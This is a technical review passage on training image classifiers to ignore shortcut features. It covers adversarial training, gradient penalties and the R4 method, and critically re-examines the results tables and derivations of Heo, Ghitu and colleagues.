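Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, write the worst-case loss as

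(1/n) Σ (|y_i − x_i · β| + κ‖β‖_*)²

where ‖β‖_* is the sum of the absolute coefficients under the ℓ∞ rule and their ordinary length under the ℓ₂ rule. As in the calculation above, the adversary adds a fixed amount to the absolute error of every example. Multiplying out the square gives the ordinary squared error, a term equal to 2κ‖β‖_* times the average absolute error, and a last term κ²‖β‖_*².

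Under the ℓ∞ rule, this is close to the *lasso*, which minimises squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The lasso sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training does too. Under the ℓ₂ rule, it is closest to *ridge regression*, which penalises the squared coefficients and usually makes them small rather than zero.

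An older theorem by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, which Ribeiro and colleagues restate, connects the *square-root lasso*, a variant of the lasso, to a different adversary. This adversary can alter the whole table of training data, but the length of the change to each column (one feature across all examples) is limited. In the worst case, the column changes line up with the errors and together add a multiple of Σ|β_j| to the length of the error vector, which gives the square-root lasso's objective. Adversarial training instead limits the change to each row (one example).

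Ribeiro and colleagues also show that ℓ∞ adversarial training has the same solution as the ordinary lasso for some λ when the labels are positive, the features have mean zero, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label. Every error then has the same sign, so the average absolute error is constant and the penalty doesn't depend on how well the model fits. The match is approximate under looser conditions, such as features distributed symmetrically around zero. In a dataset of 442 diabetes patients and 10 features, the two methods' coefficients followed almost identical paths as the radius or the penalty changed.

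The methods differ when the model can fit the training data exactly, as it usually can when p is larger than n. Lasso solutions approach an exact fit only as λ goes to zero. Adversarial training produces the exact fit with the smallest ‖β‖_* at every radius up to a threshold. The simplest case in the paper has one example with label 1 and an input x of length 1. For coefficients a·x, the worst-case error is |1 − a| + κ|a|, which is lowest at a = 1 if κ is below 1 and at a = 0 if κ is above 1.

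The ℓ∞ rows of the table show a similar switch. A model that uses only the copies of y has no error, so the penalty term containing the average error is zero and only κ²W² remains. When κ is small, this remaining penalty is too small to outweigh the perfect fit. In most of Ribeiro and colleagues' simulations, the threshold rose as they added features. A developer who keeps a small radius while adding features could therefore end up with a model that fits the training data exactly, as if the radius were close to zero.

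In an experiment with genetic data from wheat with 1,000 features, ℓ∞ adversarial training at its best radius and the lasso both clearly beat the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. With more features, the three methods performed about equally well.

### How the error grows with the number of features

Theory also gives upper limits on the *prediction error*, the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions on the training inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues assume fixed inputs, feature values no larger than M, and normal noise with standard deviation σ. If the radius is proportional to M√(log p/n) and the sum of the absolute true coefficients stays fixed, the prediction error is, with high probability, at most of order Mσ√(log p/n).

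*High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proves a faster rate under stronger assumptions. Only s of the p true coefficients may be nonzero, p must exceed n, and the inputs must satisfy a *restricted eigenvalue condition*. Roughly, this condition requires that any change to the coefficients concentrated on a few features also changes the predictions. The prediction error is then of order s · log p/n. No method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor across all problems with s nonzero coefficients.

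Both rates depend on p only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand features to a million doubles log p, so with everything else fixed, the first limit rises by a factor of 1.4 and the second by a factor of 2. In the noise model of Proposition 1, a thousandfold increase in D requires a thousandfold increase in the noise variance to keep the irrelevant weight constant.

These results describe how the limits grow, but the limits themselves can be very loose. Xie and Huo's limit is at least 31,000 times ‖β*‖² · s · log p/n, which is uninformative for most realistic datasets. Their radius is also large in practice. For 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, it is about 0.5, with features scaled to have a root mean square of at most 1.

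### Why these guarantees do not cover shortcuts

The regression results do not carry over to a feature like the coloured patch, because its coefficient in the training data is not zero. In the data of Proposition 1, the irrelevant features determine y exactly, and the relevant feature adds no information about y once they are known. A method that recovers the true coefficients would therefore give weight to the irrelevant features.

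The restricted eigenvalue condition fails for the same data because moving weight from one copy of y to another leaves every prediction unchanged, which the condition excludes.

The missing mask matters even more. Suppose the adversary in the Proposition 1 model may move the relevant feature as well. If the weights are positive and sum to one, the sum of the absolute weights is one however the model divides them, so the adversary does the same damage to every such model. Only the ordinary error then distinguishes them, and it is lowest when all the weight is on the irrelevant features. An unmasked ℓ∞ adversary therefore leaves this shortcut in place at every radius. (Ordinary adversarial training can behave differently with other data, such as in a model by Tsipras and colleagues that a later section describes.)

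With a fixed mask, the adversary adds κ times the sum of the absolute weights on the features the developer has masked. This works like a lasso penalty on those features only, so the relevant feature can keep its full weight. The mask specifies that the relevant feature is preferable, which the training data cannot do.

A formula that works well in ordinary regression could give a radius too small to remove a shortcut. In the regression theory, a suitable radius does not depend on the size of the label noise. An irrelevant feature correlates with the errors only by chance, and rescaling the noise changes that correlation and the average error by the same factor. For a shortcut, the correlation is systematic, and the necessary radius √(π/(2K)) grows with the noise in the relevant feature.

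### Input dimension and the choice of norm

Adding features can make a linear model more or less vulnerable to perturbations, depending on whether training and testing use matching norms. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients became more robust to ℓ∞ perturbations as they added features. But for the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, their upper bound on the damage from an ℓ∞ perturbation grows with √p, where p is the number of features.

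The factor √p comes from the difference between the two norms. If a model has p weights of size 1/√p, the weight vector has length 1 for every p, but the absolute values of the weights add up to √p. A perturbation of 0.01 per feature can therefore move the output by 0.1 when there are 100 features and by 1 when there are 10,000.

The same mismatch affects gradient penalties on masks. The usual penalty limits the length of the masked gradient, but recolouring a decoy changes all its pixels at once, as an ℓ∞ perturbation does. If the masked gradient has length g and stays constant over the change, shifting D pixels by κ each can change the output by up to κg√D. The factor √D is 4 for a 4-by-4 patch and about 20 for half of a 28-by-28 image, so the same gradient length allows an output change about five times as large in the second case.

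Xie and Huo also study *group adversarial training*, in which the limit on the perturbation applies to groups of features. They obtain a faster rate if the nonzero coefficients fall into a few groups. A patch is a natural group, but its ℓ₂ limit would have to grow with the square root of the number of pixels in the patch to avoid the dilution shown in the table.

### Where non-linear networks can fail

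Heo and colleagues say perturbation training is weak because the worst perturbation is hard to find when there are many irrelevant features. Proposition 1 cannot show this, because it concerns a linear model, for which the worst perturbation is easy to find. Two constructed networks, neither from the paper, show how the difficulty can arise in non-linear models.

The first concerns PGD. If the clip model from earlier uses the average of D irrelevant features, each equal to 1, its output is clip(10 × average, −1, 1). PGD still depends on a random start that brings the average below 0.1. With a radius of 1.5, one start in five did this for a single feature. With 10 features, each drawn independently, about one start in 3,600 does, and with 100 features practically none do. Random starts fail for the same reason as Avg-Ex, which is that independent draws average out. Random restarts are a much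 weaker safeguard when D is large.

Interval bounds do not have this problem, because they always include the case in which all the features change together. However, they can become looser as D grows. In the earlier example, relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂) with x₁ = 1, we can replace x₂ with the sum S of D irrelevant features, all equal to zero in training. With κ = 0.001 and D up to 1,000, S stays between −1 and 1, so the output is exactly 2 for every permitted perturbation. Interval bound propagation, however, gives a range of 2 ± 2κD, which is 2 ± 0.002 for one irrelevant feature and 2 ± 2 for 1,000. The false sensitivity that IBP-Ex penalises therefore grows with D, which could require a smaller radius.

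The experiments partly fit this analysis. On the half-image Decoy-MNIST, where every pixel of a large decoy reveals the label, random noise gave an average accuracy of 29.5%, compared with about 68% for both PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex, as one would expect if independent noise averages out. Other factors besides the number of masked pixels also matter. On Plant, where the mask covers the whole background, noise raised worst-group accuracy from 54.8% to 64.5%. Heo and colleagues suggest that the misleading patterns in those backgrounds are unstable enough for simple noise to destroy them, whereas a uniform decoy repeats the same signal in every pixel.

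All the methods did equally well on the older Decoy-MNIST, which has a much smaller decoy. Comparing it with the newer version is the closest thing to a direct test of the number of irrelevant features, but the two versions differ in more than decoy size. A cleaner experiment would enlarge the decoy step by step in otherwise identical images and retune the radius and penalty strength at each size.

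## How much is gained by combining perturbation training with a gradient penalty?

In experiments by Heo and colleagues, adding a gradient penalty to perturbation training raised worst-group accuracy on Decoy-MNIST from about 50% to about 95%. The gains on real photographs were much smaller. The best combination beat the best single method by 1.6 points on Plant and 3.1 points on ISIC.

### The loss and the experiment

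Combined training adds the two kinds of term to the ordinary loss:

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · ℓ_pert + λ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

Here ℓ_pert is either the loss on the perturbed image that PGD finds or the worst-case loss from interval bounds. The penalty reduces the slope at the original image, and the perturbation term reduces the loss in the region around it.

Heo and colleagues compared nine methods. Besides those already described, they included *group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019. Group DRO trains the model to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and uses group labels instead of masks. Heo and colleagues call the comparison unfair to group DRO because masks carry more information than group labels.

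The networks were small. The one for Decoy-MNIST was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 512 units, and the one for Plant and ISIC had four convolutional and three fully connected layers. (The paper's appendix attaches these descriptions to the wrong datasets, since it lists a network with ten outputs for ISIC and one with two outputs for Decoy-MNIST.) Each result on these three datasets is an average over three runs, with settings chosen on validation data. The Decoy-MNIST validation images had mismatched decoys like the test images, an advantage that a developer with ordinary validation data would not have.

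The combinations did not benefit from extra tuning. Heo and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and four weight decay strengths for the gradient penalty alone. For IBP-Ex with the penalty, they set λ to 1 on every dataset and kept the weight decay that suited the untreated model.

| Worst-group / average accuracy (%) | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10.5 / 15.1 | 54.8 / 71.3 | 55.9 / 77.3 |
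| Group DRO | 28.1 / 64.1 | 58.0 / 74.2 | 58.5 / 66.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 / 72.5 | 68.2 / 72.4 | 60.2 / 76.4 |
| CDEP | 10.0 / 14.5 | 54.2 / 67.9 | 60.9 / 73.4 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 / 29.5 | 64.5 / 76.3 | 55.2 / 77.1 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 / 67.6 | 78.5 / 79.8 | 64.4 / 78.7 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 / 68.1 | 73.8 / 76.6 | 64.2 / 75.1 |
| PGD-Ex + gradient penalty | 95.8 / 96.9 | 76.7 / 79.4 | 67.5 / 79.6 |
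| IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | 95.0 / 96.9 | 80.1 / 81.7 | 65.2 / 78.4 |

The gain on Decoy-MNIST is far too large to be due to chance, because the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy is below 2.1 points for both combinations and for each method they combine.

On Plant, the penalty clearly helped IBP-Ex, which gained 6.3 points in the worst group. PGD-Ex lost 1.8 points, but that is only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference, so the penalty may have had no effect on it. Heo and colleagues' PGD-Ex result on Plant contradicts their claim that the combined methods beat their constituents on all the datasets.

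They also claim to have cut the error rate by 20–90% compared with the previous best method. That figure includes the gain from perturbation training itself as well as any gain from adding a penalty. On Plant, the best earlier method has a worst-group error of 31.8%. PGD-Ex alone reduces it to 21.5% and the best combination reduces it to 19.9%, so most of the improvement comes from perturbation training.

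### Little sign of a gain on skin images

On ISIC, the penalty added 3.1 points of worst-group accuracy to PGD-Ex and 1.0 to IBP-Ex. Both gains are close to their standard errors.

Among images without a patch, the untreated model is 23.7 points more accurate on cancers than on harmless images. This gap shrinks to 0.8 points for PGD-Ex with the penalty and 2.3 for IBP-Ex with the penalty, which Heo and colleagues take as another sign that the model depends less on the patch. But IBP-Ex alone already has a gap of 0.7, and a model can also close the gap by diagnosing cancer less often. The average of the accuracies on the two groups is 67.8% for both the untreated model and IBP-Ex with the penalty, and 70.0% for PGD-Ex with the penalty. The combinations are therefore hardly better than the untreated model at distinguishing cancers from harmless images, although their accuracy is more even across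 the two groups.

Heo and colleagues measured reliance on the patches more directly by filling them in. This lowered accuracy on harmless images from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP-Ex with the penalty. IBP-Ex alone also lost about 17 points, so this test gives no evidence that the penalty reduced reliance on the patches. Heo and colleagues did not report the same test for PGD-Ex with the penalty.

### Why does the combination work so well on Decoy-MNIST?

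Heo and colleagues explain the gain with two measures of the input gradient: s₁, the median length of the masked gradient, and s₂, the median ratio of the masked gradient to the relevant gradient.

| Decoy-MNIST | s₁ | s₂ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 72.5% |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 | 68.1% |

The gradient penalty weakens the model's response to both the decoy and the digit. IBP-Ex makes the model respond more to the digit relative to the decoy, but leaves a large gradient on the decoy. According to Heo and colleagues, combining the two keeps the decoy gradient small both in absolute terms and relative to the digit gradient, which explains the combined model's higher accuracy. They give no gradient figures for that model.

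This explanation has a gap, because s₁ depends on the scale of the output. If f stands for the class scores, dividing all the IBP-Ex model's scores by about 2,900 would reduce its s₁ to 0.0023 without changing s₂ or any prediction. The rescaled model would have the same s₁ as the penalised model and a lower s₂, but its accuracy would still be 68.1%. Low values of both measures are therefore not enough to produce an accuracy of 97%. The ratio s₂ doesn't predict accuracy here either, since the model with the lower s₂ is slightly less accurate. Both measures describe the slope at training images, where the decoy matches the digit, whereas the test replaces the decoy with a different one.

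The number of irrelevant features does not provide the missing explanation either. In the linear model of the previous section, a squared gradient penalty becomes weaker as features are added, just as random noise does. We can extend that model to the combination with a short calculation that is not in the paper. With K = 10, an ℓ∞ adversary of radius 0.3 leaves 0.63 of the weight on the irrelevant features, however many there are. A squared penalty with λ = 1 adds λW²/D to the loss, where W is the share of the weight on the irrelevant features and D is their number. The share that minimizes the loss is then 0.02 for one irrelevant feature, 0.18 for 10, 0.50 for 100 and 0.61 for 1,000. In this model, the penalty contributes least when there are many irrelevant features, yet the largest gain in the experiments came on Decoy-MNIST, where the mask covers more than a thousand numbers per image.

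The cause must therefore lie in how non-linear networks train. Heo and colleagues initially suspected that IBP-Ex learns the decoy while its radius is still small. If so, the penalty may help by preventing this. But that explanation may not apply to PGD-Ex, which gained just as much, because they describe no gradual increase in its radius.

A broader version of the idea would cover both methods. The colour of a block is much easier to learn than the shape of a digit, so a network may come to rely on colour before it has learned anything about shape. A penalty applied from the first step would slow this, so the perturbation term would act on a model that does not yet depend heavily on the decoy. The penalty might also make the output vary more simply with the decoy, which would bring PGD closer to the true worst case and tighten the interval bounds. Switching the penalty off partway through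 training would help to distinguish these possibilities, as would comparing the PGD loss with the loss found by a much longer search.

In principle, the two terms could also fail together. The clip model from earlier sections is flat at every training point, so neither the penalty nor a PGD search that starts at a training point would correct it. The 96.9% accuracy with mismatched decoys rules out this failure on Decoy-MNIST.

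### Other penalties in the combination

Heo and colleagues also paired PGD-Ex with penalties on other explanations. Adding CDEP, which had not helped on Decoy-MNIST when used alone, raised the average accuracy of PGD-Ex from 67.6% to 84.8% and its worst-group accuracy from 51.4% to 64.2%. Adding a penalty on integrated gradients, also weak on its own, raised average accuracy to 80.5% and worst-group accuracy to 62.1%.

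A penalty can thus improve PGD-Ex considerably even if it achieves almost nothing alone, which suggests that it changes how perturbation training proceeds rather than just adding its own effect. Combining PGD-Ex with the plain gradient penalty still worked best by far.

The gain did not appear with a different kind of network. Heo and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and uses weights, called *attention*, to control how much each patch influences the others. Their penalty applied to the attention on the decoy, not to the gradient. Worst-group accuracy was 37.4% with PGD-Ex alone and 39.4% with the penalty added, a difference smaller than its standard error. Average accuracy fell from 64.6% to 63.1%. They did not try the gradient penalty on this network, so either the network or the change of penalty could explain the missing gain.

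### How sensitive is the result to λ and the radius?

Heo and colleagues varied the two settings of PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty on Decoy-MNIST, changing one at a time:

| Penalty strength λ | Radius κ | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 75.5% | 57.2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 95.6% | 93.0% |
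| 5 | 3 | 91.6% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 58.5% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 4 | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 93.8% | 86.3% |

Both terms are necessary. Worst-group accuracy is 57.2% with a negligible penalty and 40.1% with a negligible perturbation radius. The combination works well across a wide range of settings, with worst-group accuracy above 91% for λ from 0.1 to 1.5 at a radius of 3, and for radii from 1 to 4 at λ = 1.

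Setting either value too high does some harm. Raising the radius from 4 to 5 lowers worst-group accuracy by about nine points, though the combination still does far better than PGD-Ex alone at radius 5 (42.6%).

The steps in the table are too coarse to show where either term starts to work. Worst-group accuracy rises from 30.0% to 91.3% as the radius grows from 0.1 to 1, and from 57.2% to 94.2% as λ grows a thousandfold, with no intermediate settings in the table.

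### A row that appears under two methods

The same sensitivity table has results for the gradient penalty alone, and these conflict with the main comparison. It highlights λ = 10 as the best setting, with an average accuracy of 64.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 28.1%, but the main table gives 72.5% and 46.2%. In the main table, 64.1% and 28.1% are the results for group DRO, and the standard deviations also match, at 0.1 for both figures.

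At least one of the two entries is probably a copying error, but it is hard to tell which. There is no obvious way for group DRO to reach 64.1%. If its groups are the ten digits, every group in the training data contains only matching decoys, so the shortcut works equally well in all of them. But 64.1% also looks out of place among the results for the penalty, where average accuracy is 39.2% at λ = 5 and 49.1% at λ = 20. The highlighted setting does not have the best worst-group accuracy in its series, which is 36.2% at λ = 500.

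The penalty's result in the main table may come from λ = 1, which Heo and colleagues searched but left out of the sensitivity table, or from a different strength of weight decay. A reader could check this in the file that records their searches and best settings, which is named in the documentation of *robust mlx*, the code they released with the paper. Either way, the combination does better on Decoy-MNIST, where even the penalty's higher figure, 46.2%, is about 50 points below both combinations.

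### Salient ImageNet and leaves on noisy backgrounds

For Salient ImageNet, Heo and colleagues used images from six classes (including gorilla, dragonfly and rhinoceros beetle) and a larger network, ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. They compared four methods and left out IBP-Ex, which they recommend only for small networks.

| Salient ImageNet | RCS | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise on irrelevant regions |
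|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 47.9 | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 52.5 | 88.3% | 82.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 58.7 | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| PGD-Ex + gradient penalty | 65.0 | 94.6% | 93.8% |

The combination has the highest relative core sensitivity (RCS), at 65.0, and loses less than one point of accuracy when noise covers the irrelevant regions, compared with 3.6 points for PGD-Ex and 8.9 for the untreated model. If accuracy under noise averages at least 50%, this RCS means that the model makes 4.7 times as many errors with noise on the relevant regions as with noise on the irrelevant ones. The ratio is 3.8 for PGD-Ex and 2.8 for the untreated model. The combination also avoids most of the accuracy loss that the gradient penalty causes when used alone.

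These differences were measured on a test set of roughly 150 images, so the advantage of the combination over PGD-Ex under noise amounts to five or six images. Heo and colleagues report no standard deviations for this dataset.

Their test with noisy leaf backgrounds cannot show what the gradient penalty adds to PGD-Ex, because it has no results for PGD-Ex alone. Under the strongest noise, PGD-Ex with the penalty had an average accuracy of 67.5%, against 56.1% for the penalty alone. Under the weakest noise, the penalty alone did slightly better, with 71.6% against 69.8%. The advantage under strong noise could come entirely from perturbation training, since PGD-Ex did at least as well without the penalty as with it when the background was a single colour.

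Ghitu and colleagues later reran several of these methods on their own versions of the benchmarks. Two of the three authors, Matthew Wicker and Vihari Piratla, also worked on the original paper, so the rerun is not an independent replication.

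## Does it help to keep the gradient small in a whole neighbourhood?

The gradient penalty fails when the output is flat at the training points and steep between them. R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", extends the penalty to a neighbourhood of each training point, so it also covers some of the space in between. On all four image datasets in experiments by Ghitu and colleagues, the interval-bound version of R4 had higher worst-group accuracy than IBP-Ex combined with a gradient penalty, although the gain on ISIC was negligible. The reason for the gains is uncertain, because the paper's training formulas measure a different quantity from the one in its objective.

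### The objective

For an example x with label y and mask m, R4 minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

where the maximum is over every perturbation ξ of size at most κ. The inner mask ensures that only the irrelevant features move, and the outer mask ensures that only their gradient counts.

The clip model from earlier sections, clip(10x, −1, 1), has zero slope at both training values, 1 and −1, so the ordinary gradient penalty is zero. With a radius of 1, the neighbourhood of x = 1 runs from 0 to 2 and includes part of the ramp, where the slope is 10, so the R4 penalty is 10λ. With a radius below 0.9, the whole neighbourhood is flat and the R4 penalty is also zero.

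R4 can also penalise harmless behaviour. The steep but tiny wave 0.01·sin(1000p) from the first section gets the same penalty of 10λ, although it barely affects the output. Perturbation training would hardly penalise it.

### Random samples and gradient search

Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues propose three approximations. *Rand-R4* draws k random points from the neighbourhood, calculates the gradient at each and keeps the largest. This takes k forward and k backward passes per example.

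Random points can miss a short, steep section. In the clip model with a radius of 1.5, the neighbourhood of x = 1 runs from −0.5 to 2.5, and the ramp takes up a fifteenth of it. Ten random samples all miss the ramp about half the time. If the ramp is ten times as steep, it is a tenth as wide, and ten samples all miss it 94% of the time. Perturbation training avoids this problem because a sample anywhere on the far side of the ramp gives a wrong prediction.

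*Adv-R4* adapts the search from PGD-Ex so that each step raises the measured gradient instead of the loss. Ghitu and colleagues count 2k forward and 2k backward passes for a search of k steps. Like sampling, the search can underestimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood but not overestimate it.

This search is difficult in ReLU networks because their class scores are piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and changes only by jumping at the boundaries, so the search has no direction to follow. When Wicker and colleagues ran a similar search, they replaced ReLU with softplus, the smooth function log(1 + e^a). The image networks that Ghitu and colleagues trained from scratch all use ReLU. If f is a probability or the loss instead of a class score, its gradient varies within a piece and the search can move. But it then follows changes in the model's confidence, which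 don't necessarily lead to the next steep piece.

### Calculating a gradient interval

*Cert-R4* uses interval bounds on the gradient, following the method that Wicker and colleagues introduced to certify explanations. It extends interval bound propagation from the forward pass to the backward pass, which calculates the gradient:

1. The forward pass finds an interval for the input to every unit, as in IBP-Ex.
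2. Each relu unit gets an interval for its slope. The slope is 1 if the unit's whole input interval is positive, 0 if it is all negative, and anywhere from 0 to 1 if the interval contains zero.
3. The backward pass starts at the output and multiplies these slopes by the weights, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features. To multiply two intervals, it calculates the four products of their ends and keeps the smallest and largest.

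The result is a lower and an upper bound on each feature's gradient, valid for every permitted perturbation. As an example, take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(3x₂ − 1)

at the point (1, 0), where x₂ is irrelevant and may move by up to 0.5. The input to the first unit lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so its slope is 1. The input to the second lies between −2.5 and 0.5, so its slope is somewhere from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₂ is 2 × 1 from the first unit plus 3 × (0 to 1) from the second, which gives the interval [2, 5]. This is exact, since the true gradient is 2 for x₂ below one third and 5 above it.

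The interval can also be too wide. For example, relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂) equals x₂, so its slope is 1. Near x₂ = 0, the input to either unit can be positive or negative, so each unit's contribution to the slope is bounded between 0 and 1. Adding these bounds gives [0, 2], which is too wide because the calculation bounds each unit separately, although exactly one is active at a time.

Wicker and colleagues also let the weights vary within intervals, to certify against attacks that alter the model. For this they use a faster rule for multiplying intervals, whose results always contain the true range but can be too wide. For two numbers between 0 and 2, it gives a product between −2 and 4, when the true range is 0 to 4. Cert-R4 keeps the weights fixed, so it avoids this error.

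Ghitu and colleagues say that Cert-R4 needs two forward and two backward passes, although they note in their appendix that interval operations can take up to four times as much computation as ordinary ones. Either way, it should take less computation than a ten-step search. Wicker and colleagues' method covers fully connected and convolutional layers, but not pooling or batch normalisation, which many larger image networks contain.

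### The training formulas measure change instead of size

The R4 objective penalises the size of the masked gradient. In both the preprint and the published version, however, the formulas for the three image procedures measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the unperturbed training point. Rand-R4 uses the largest value of ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ over the sampled points x′, and Adv-R4 searches for the point where this difference is largest. For each feature, Cert-R4 uses the distance from the unperturbed gradient to the farther end of the interval. In the numerical example, the unperturbed gradient is 2 and the interval is [2, 5], so Cert-R4 gives 3, whereas the objective gives 5.

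This difference matters for a linear model such as 5x₂, which relies entirely on the irrelevant feature x₂ and has a gradient of 5 everywhere. The stated objective would give a penalty of 5λ, but all three formulas give zero. Ghitu and colleagues claim that if the Cert-R4 value is small enough, changes in the masked region provably alter neither the prediction nor its gradient. The linear model is a counterexample to the claim about the prediction.

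Another problem with the Adv-R4 formula is that its search starts at the training point, where the difference between the two gradients is zero. This is the minimum, so the search has no direction to climb in. Starting from a random point would avoid this, as would searching for a large gradient instead of a large change in the gradient.

Measuring the change does suit Wicker and colleagues' purpose, which was to stop attackers from manipulating explanations. They add the widths of all the gradient intervals to the usual training loss. This penalty is zero when the model is linear around each training point, however steep it is there. They also describe an earlier method by Chen and colleagues (2019) that searches for the largest change in the gradient, much as Adv-R4 does but without a mask.

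An experiment by Wicker and colleagues illustrates how such a penalty can leave a network's reliance on a feature in place. They altered some labels in two financial datasets to favour the majority group over the minority, so that a network would learn to use a sensitive feature such as gender. They then measured that feature's share of the total input gradient. The bias was much easier to detect from this share in networks trained with the width penalty than in the others. The experiment used no masks and penalised every feature equally, so it does not test R4, but it does show that keeping the gradient stable is a different goal from making it small.

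Ghitu and colleagues may have trained on something closer to their objective. Their procedures for text use the gradient itself rather than its change. They also say that R4 is meant to reduce both the ordinary gradient penalty and the change in the gradient. Reducing both would keep the R4 maximum small, because the masked gradient at any nearby point is at most as long as the masked gradient at the training point plus the change between them. That sum is also never more than three times the R4 maximum. However, the published objective adds only one term to the usual loss, and they do not explain how their image procedures fit it. Their released code would show which quantity they penalised.

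The good results of Cert-R4 do not settle the question, because it could reduce reliance on a decoy even if training used the formula exactly as written. Loose intervals can penalise a linear shortcut by accident. If the network computes the shortcut x₂ in the form relu(x₂) − relu(−x₂), the gradient interval near zero is [0, 2] and the true gradient is 1, so the formula gives 1 instead of 0. If it uses the form relu(x₂ + 5) − 5, the unit stays active for any radius below 5 and the formula gives zero.

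### What a bounded gradient guarantees

Suppose training has achieved the stated objective, so that the length of the masked gradient is at most δ throughout the neighbourhood. According to Ghitu and colleagues, moving the masked features a distance r within it then changes the output by at most

δr(1 + r/2)

They derive this from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the change by the slope times r plus half the second derivative times r². To bound the second term, they state that a limit of δ on the gradient is also a limit on the second derivatives. This is false. For example, the slope of 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 1,000. The argument also doesn't fit relu networks, whose second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The slope of a relu network changes only at the bends, where there is no second derivative.

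A simpler argument gives a better result. Along a straight line, the change in output equals the average slope times the distance, so if the slope never exceeds δ, the output changes by at most δr over a distance r. This is the mean value theorem, and the same bound holds for ReLU networks because they are continuous and piecewise linear.

The published limit is therefore correct but unnecessarily high. If a 4-by-4 patch has a masked gradient of at most 0.01 and each pixel may move by 0.5, the distance r is at most 2. The output can change by at most 0.02, while the published formula allows 0.04. (In the appendix, the formal statement defines δ as the measured change in the gradient instead of its size. With that definition, the limit for the linear model 5x₂ would be zero, which is wrong.)

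The correction also removes an argument for R4 over combined training. Ghitu and colleagues say that IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty overlooks the δr²/2 term, which comes from changes in the gradient away from the training point, but that term is not needed. IBP-Ex also already covers the full effect of every permitted perturbation on the output, including the effect of any change in the gradient. R4 may still be easier to train or lead to better solutions, but this derivation does not show either.

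The guarantee covers only inputs within the neighbourhood. In the clip model with a radius of 0.5, both relu units stay active throughout the neighbourhood and their slopes cancel, so Cert-R4 computes a gradient interval of exactly zero and does not penalise the shortcut. IBP-Ex gives a loose output interval for the same network and radius, and would push the weights down. It therefore protects better against the shortcut here, although its calculation is less accurate.

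With a radius of 1, the neighbourhoods around x = 1 and x = −1 meet at zero, so a slope limit of δ in both means that the output differs by at most 2δ between the two training values. The cancerous skin images have no masked features, so R4, like the gradient penalty and perturbation training, does not limit the effect of adding a patch to them.

### Accuracy on four image datasets

Ghitu and colleagues compared the R4 versions with earlier methods on networks they trained from scratch. The table shows worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation across runs, both in percentage points.

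| Worst-group accuracy | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 52.5 ± 10.0 | 51.7 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 ± 5.9 | 68.3 ± 8.8 | 64.8 ± 20.6 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 ± 4.2 | 67.5 ± 9.6 | 72.4 ± 21.2 | 69.6 ± 11.7 |
| IBP-Ex + gradient penalty | 88.1 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 5.6 | 76.0 ± 5.1 | 70.9 ± 2.1 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 ± 1.4 | 69.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 29.2 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
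| Adv-R4 | 89.5 ± 1.2 | 70.5 ± 1.3 | 79.2 ± 5.7 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 ± 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4.9 | 82.3 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

Cert-R4 beats the combination of IBP-Ex and a gradient penalty by 6.6 points on Decoy-MNIST, 8.0 on Decoy-DERM, 6.3 on Plant and 0.6 on ISIC. Ghitu and colleagues do not state the number of runs. If it was three, as in Heo and colleagues' experiments, the gain is about six times its standard error on Decoy-MNIST, about twice its standard error on Decoy-DERM and Plant, and a tenth of its standard error on ISIC.

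Average accuracy gives stronger evidence of a real gain on two of these datasets. On Decoy-DERM, Cert-R4 scores 78.2 ± 0.6 and IBP-Ex with the penalty scores 70.2 ± 0.9. On Plant, they score 82.7 ± 2.3 and 76.5 ± 1.6, respectively.

The spreads also imply that Ghitu and colleagues calculated worst-group accuracy by averaging each group's accuracy over the runs and then reporting the lowest average. On Decoy-DERM, the worst-group accuracy of Cert-R4 is only 0.13 points below its average accuracy, yet it varies by 4.9 points between runs while the average varies by only 0.6. If they had picked the worst group in each run, its accuracy could never exceed that run's average, so these figures would require more than a thousand runs.

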